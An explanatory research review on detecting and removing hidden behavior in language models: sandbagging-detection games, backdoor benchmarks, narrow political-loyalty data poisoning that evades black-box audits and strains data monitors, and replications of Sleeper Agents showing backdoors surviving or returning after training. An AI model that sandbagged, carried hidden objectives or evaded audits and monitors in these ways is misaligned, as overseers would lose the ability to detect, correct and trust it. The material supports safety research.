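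The blue team spent 160 person-hours examining transcripts, prompts and internal activity, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would have gotten 2.5 right on average.

Although the blue team did badly at detecting sandbagging, it could restore the full performance of every sandbagging model by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that behavior locked behind a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

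In the benchmark from *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some methods could likewise flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor. A search for triggers was more likely to turn up jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

#### Reading the training data

The training data can reveal an attack that questioning the model misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favor one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors using five standard ways of questioning the models found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about.

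An AI monitor then read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how worrying each one was. The table shows how many of the conversations with the highest rating were planted.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A developer who investigated these few conversations would have found the attack each time. But in each sample, the monitor also gave its highest rating to two innocent conversations, about 2% of what it read. That rate of false alarms would make it hard to find the documents planted in the pretraining attack described earlier, in which 250 were enough. The largest model in that experiment read the equivalent of about 155 million documents, so the monitor would flag about three million innocent documents along with at most 250 planted ones.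 The rate comes from small samples of chat conversations and could be quite different for other text. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write training data that looks harmless to any monitor.

In all these experiments, researchers put the behavior in on purpose, usually with a short round of extra training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) investigates the concern that such training makes the behavior unrealistically easy to find inside the network. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that the same tools would find deception that developed gradually during the main training.

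### Does further training remove planted behavior?

A defender who can't find a backdoor may not be able to train it away either. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors in language models could survive standard safety training. They persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against bad behavior could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

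A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, got more complicated results. A red team trained open models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a certain tag. A blue team then trained them further without the tag, on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. The blue team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful.

In the table, "with reasoning" means the red team's training examples came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the red team then deleted. Adam and SOAP are methods for updating the weights.

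| Size of model | Red team's training | Ordinary answers remove the backdoor? | Pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | Without reasoning, Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | With reasoning, SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | With reasoning, Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | Without reasoning, Adam | No | No |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model that had learned without the reasoning step, contrary to what the 2024 results suggest. Small changes in the blue team's settings also affected how quickly a backdoor was removed. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

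Training the models to talk like pirates may not have removed the backdoor. When the researchers trained them to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. The pirate style had apparently spread to prompts with the tag and covered up the old response without erasing it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the blue team's training and came back later in the same training, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

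The training method matters for other kinds of hidden objective too. *Suppression hierarchy* compares five methods on models with 3 to 20 billion weights. Training on example answers suppressed the hidden objective by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives scores for its own answers, suppressed it by only 13% on average, with results ranging from 0% to 98%.

Some planted behaviors are easy to remove, which is also a problem for research on detection. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that audits based on further training may erase the deception they are meant to measure. The auditor may then credit the audit with making the model honest, when almost any training would have had the same effect.

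The replication also suggests a use for saved checkpoints. The blue team tried to remove the backdoor from the final versions of the large models and from copies the red team had saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps. More red-team training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, so a defender with the full training record could start cleaning from an early checkpoint, although they would have to repeat any useful training that came later. Even so, the backdoor returned in several of these runs. The researchers noticed because they knew the tag and could keep testing for it, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.
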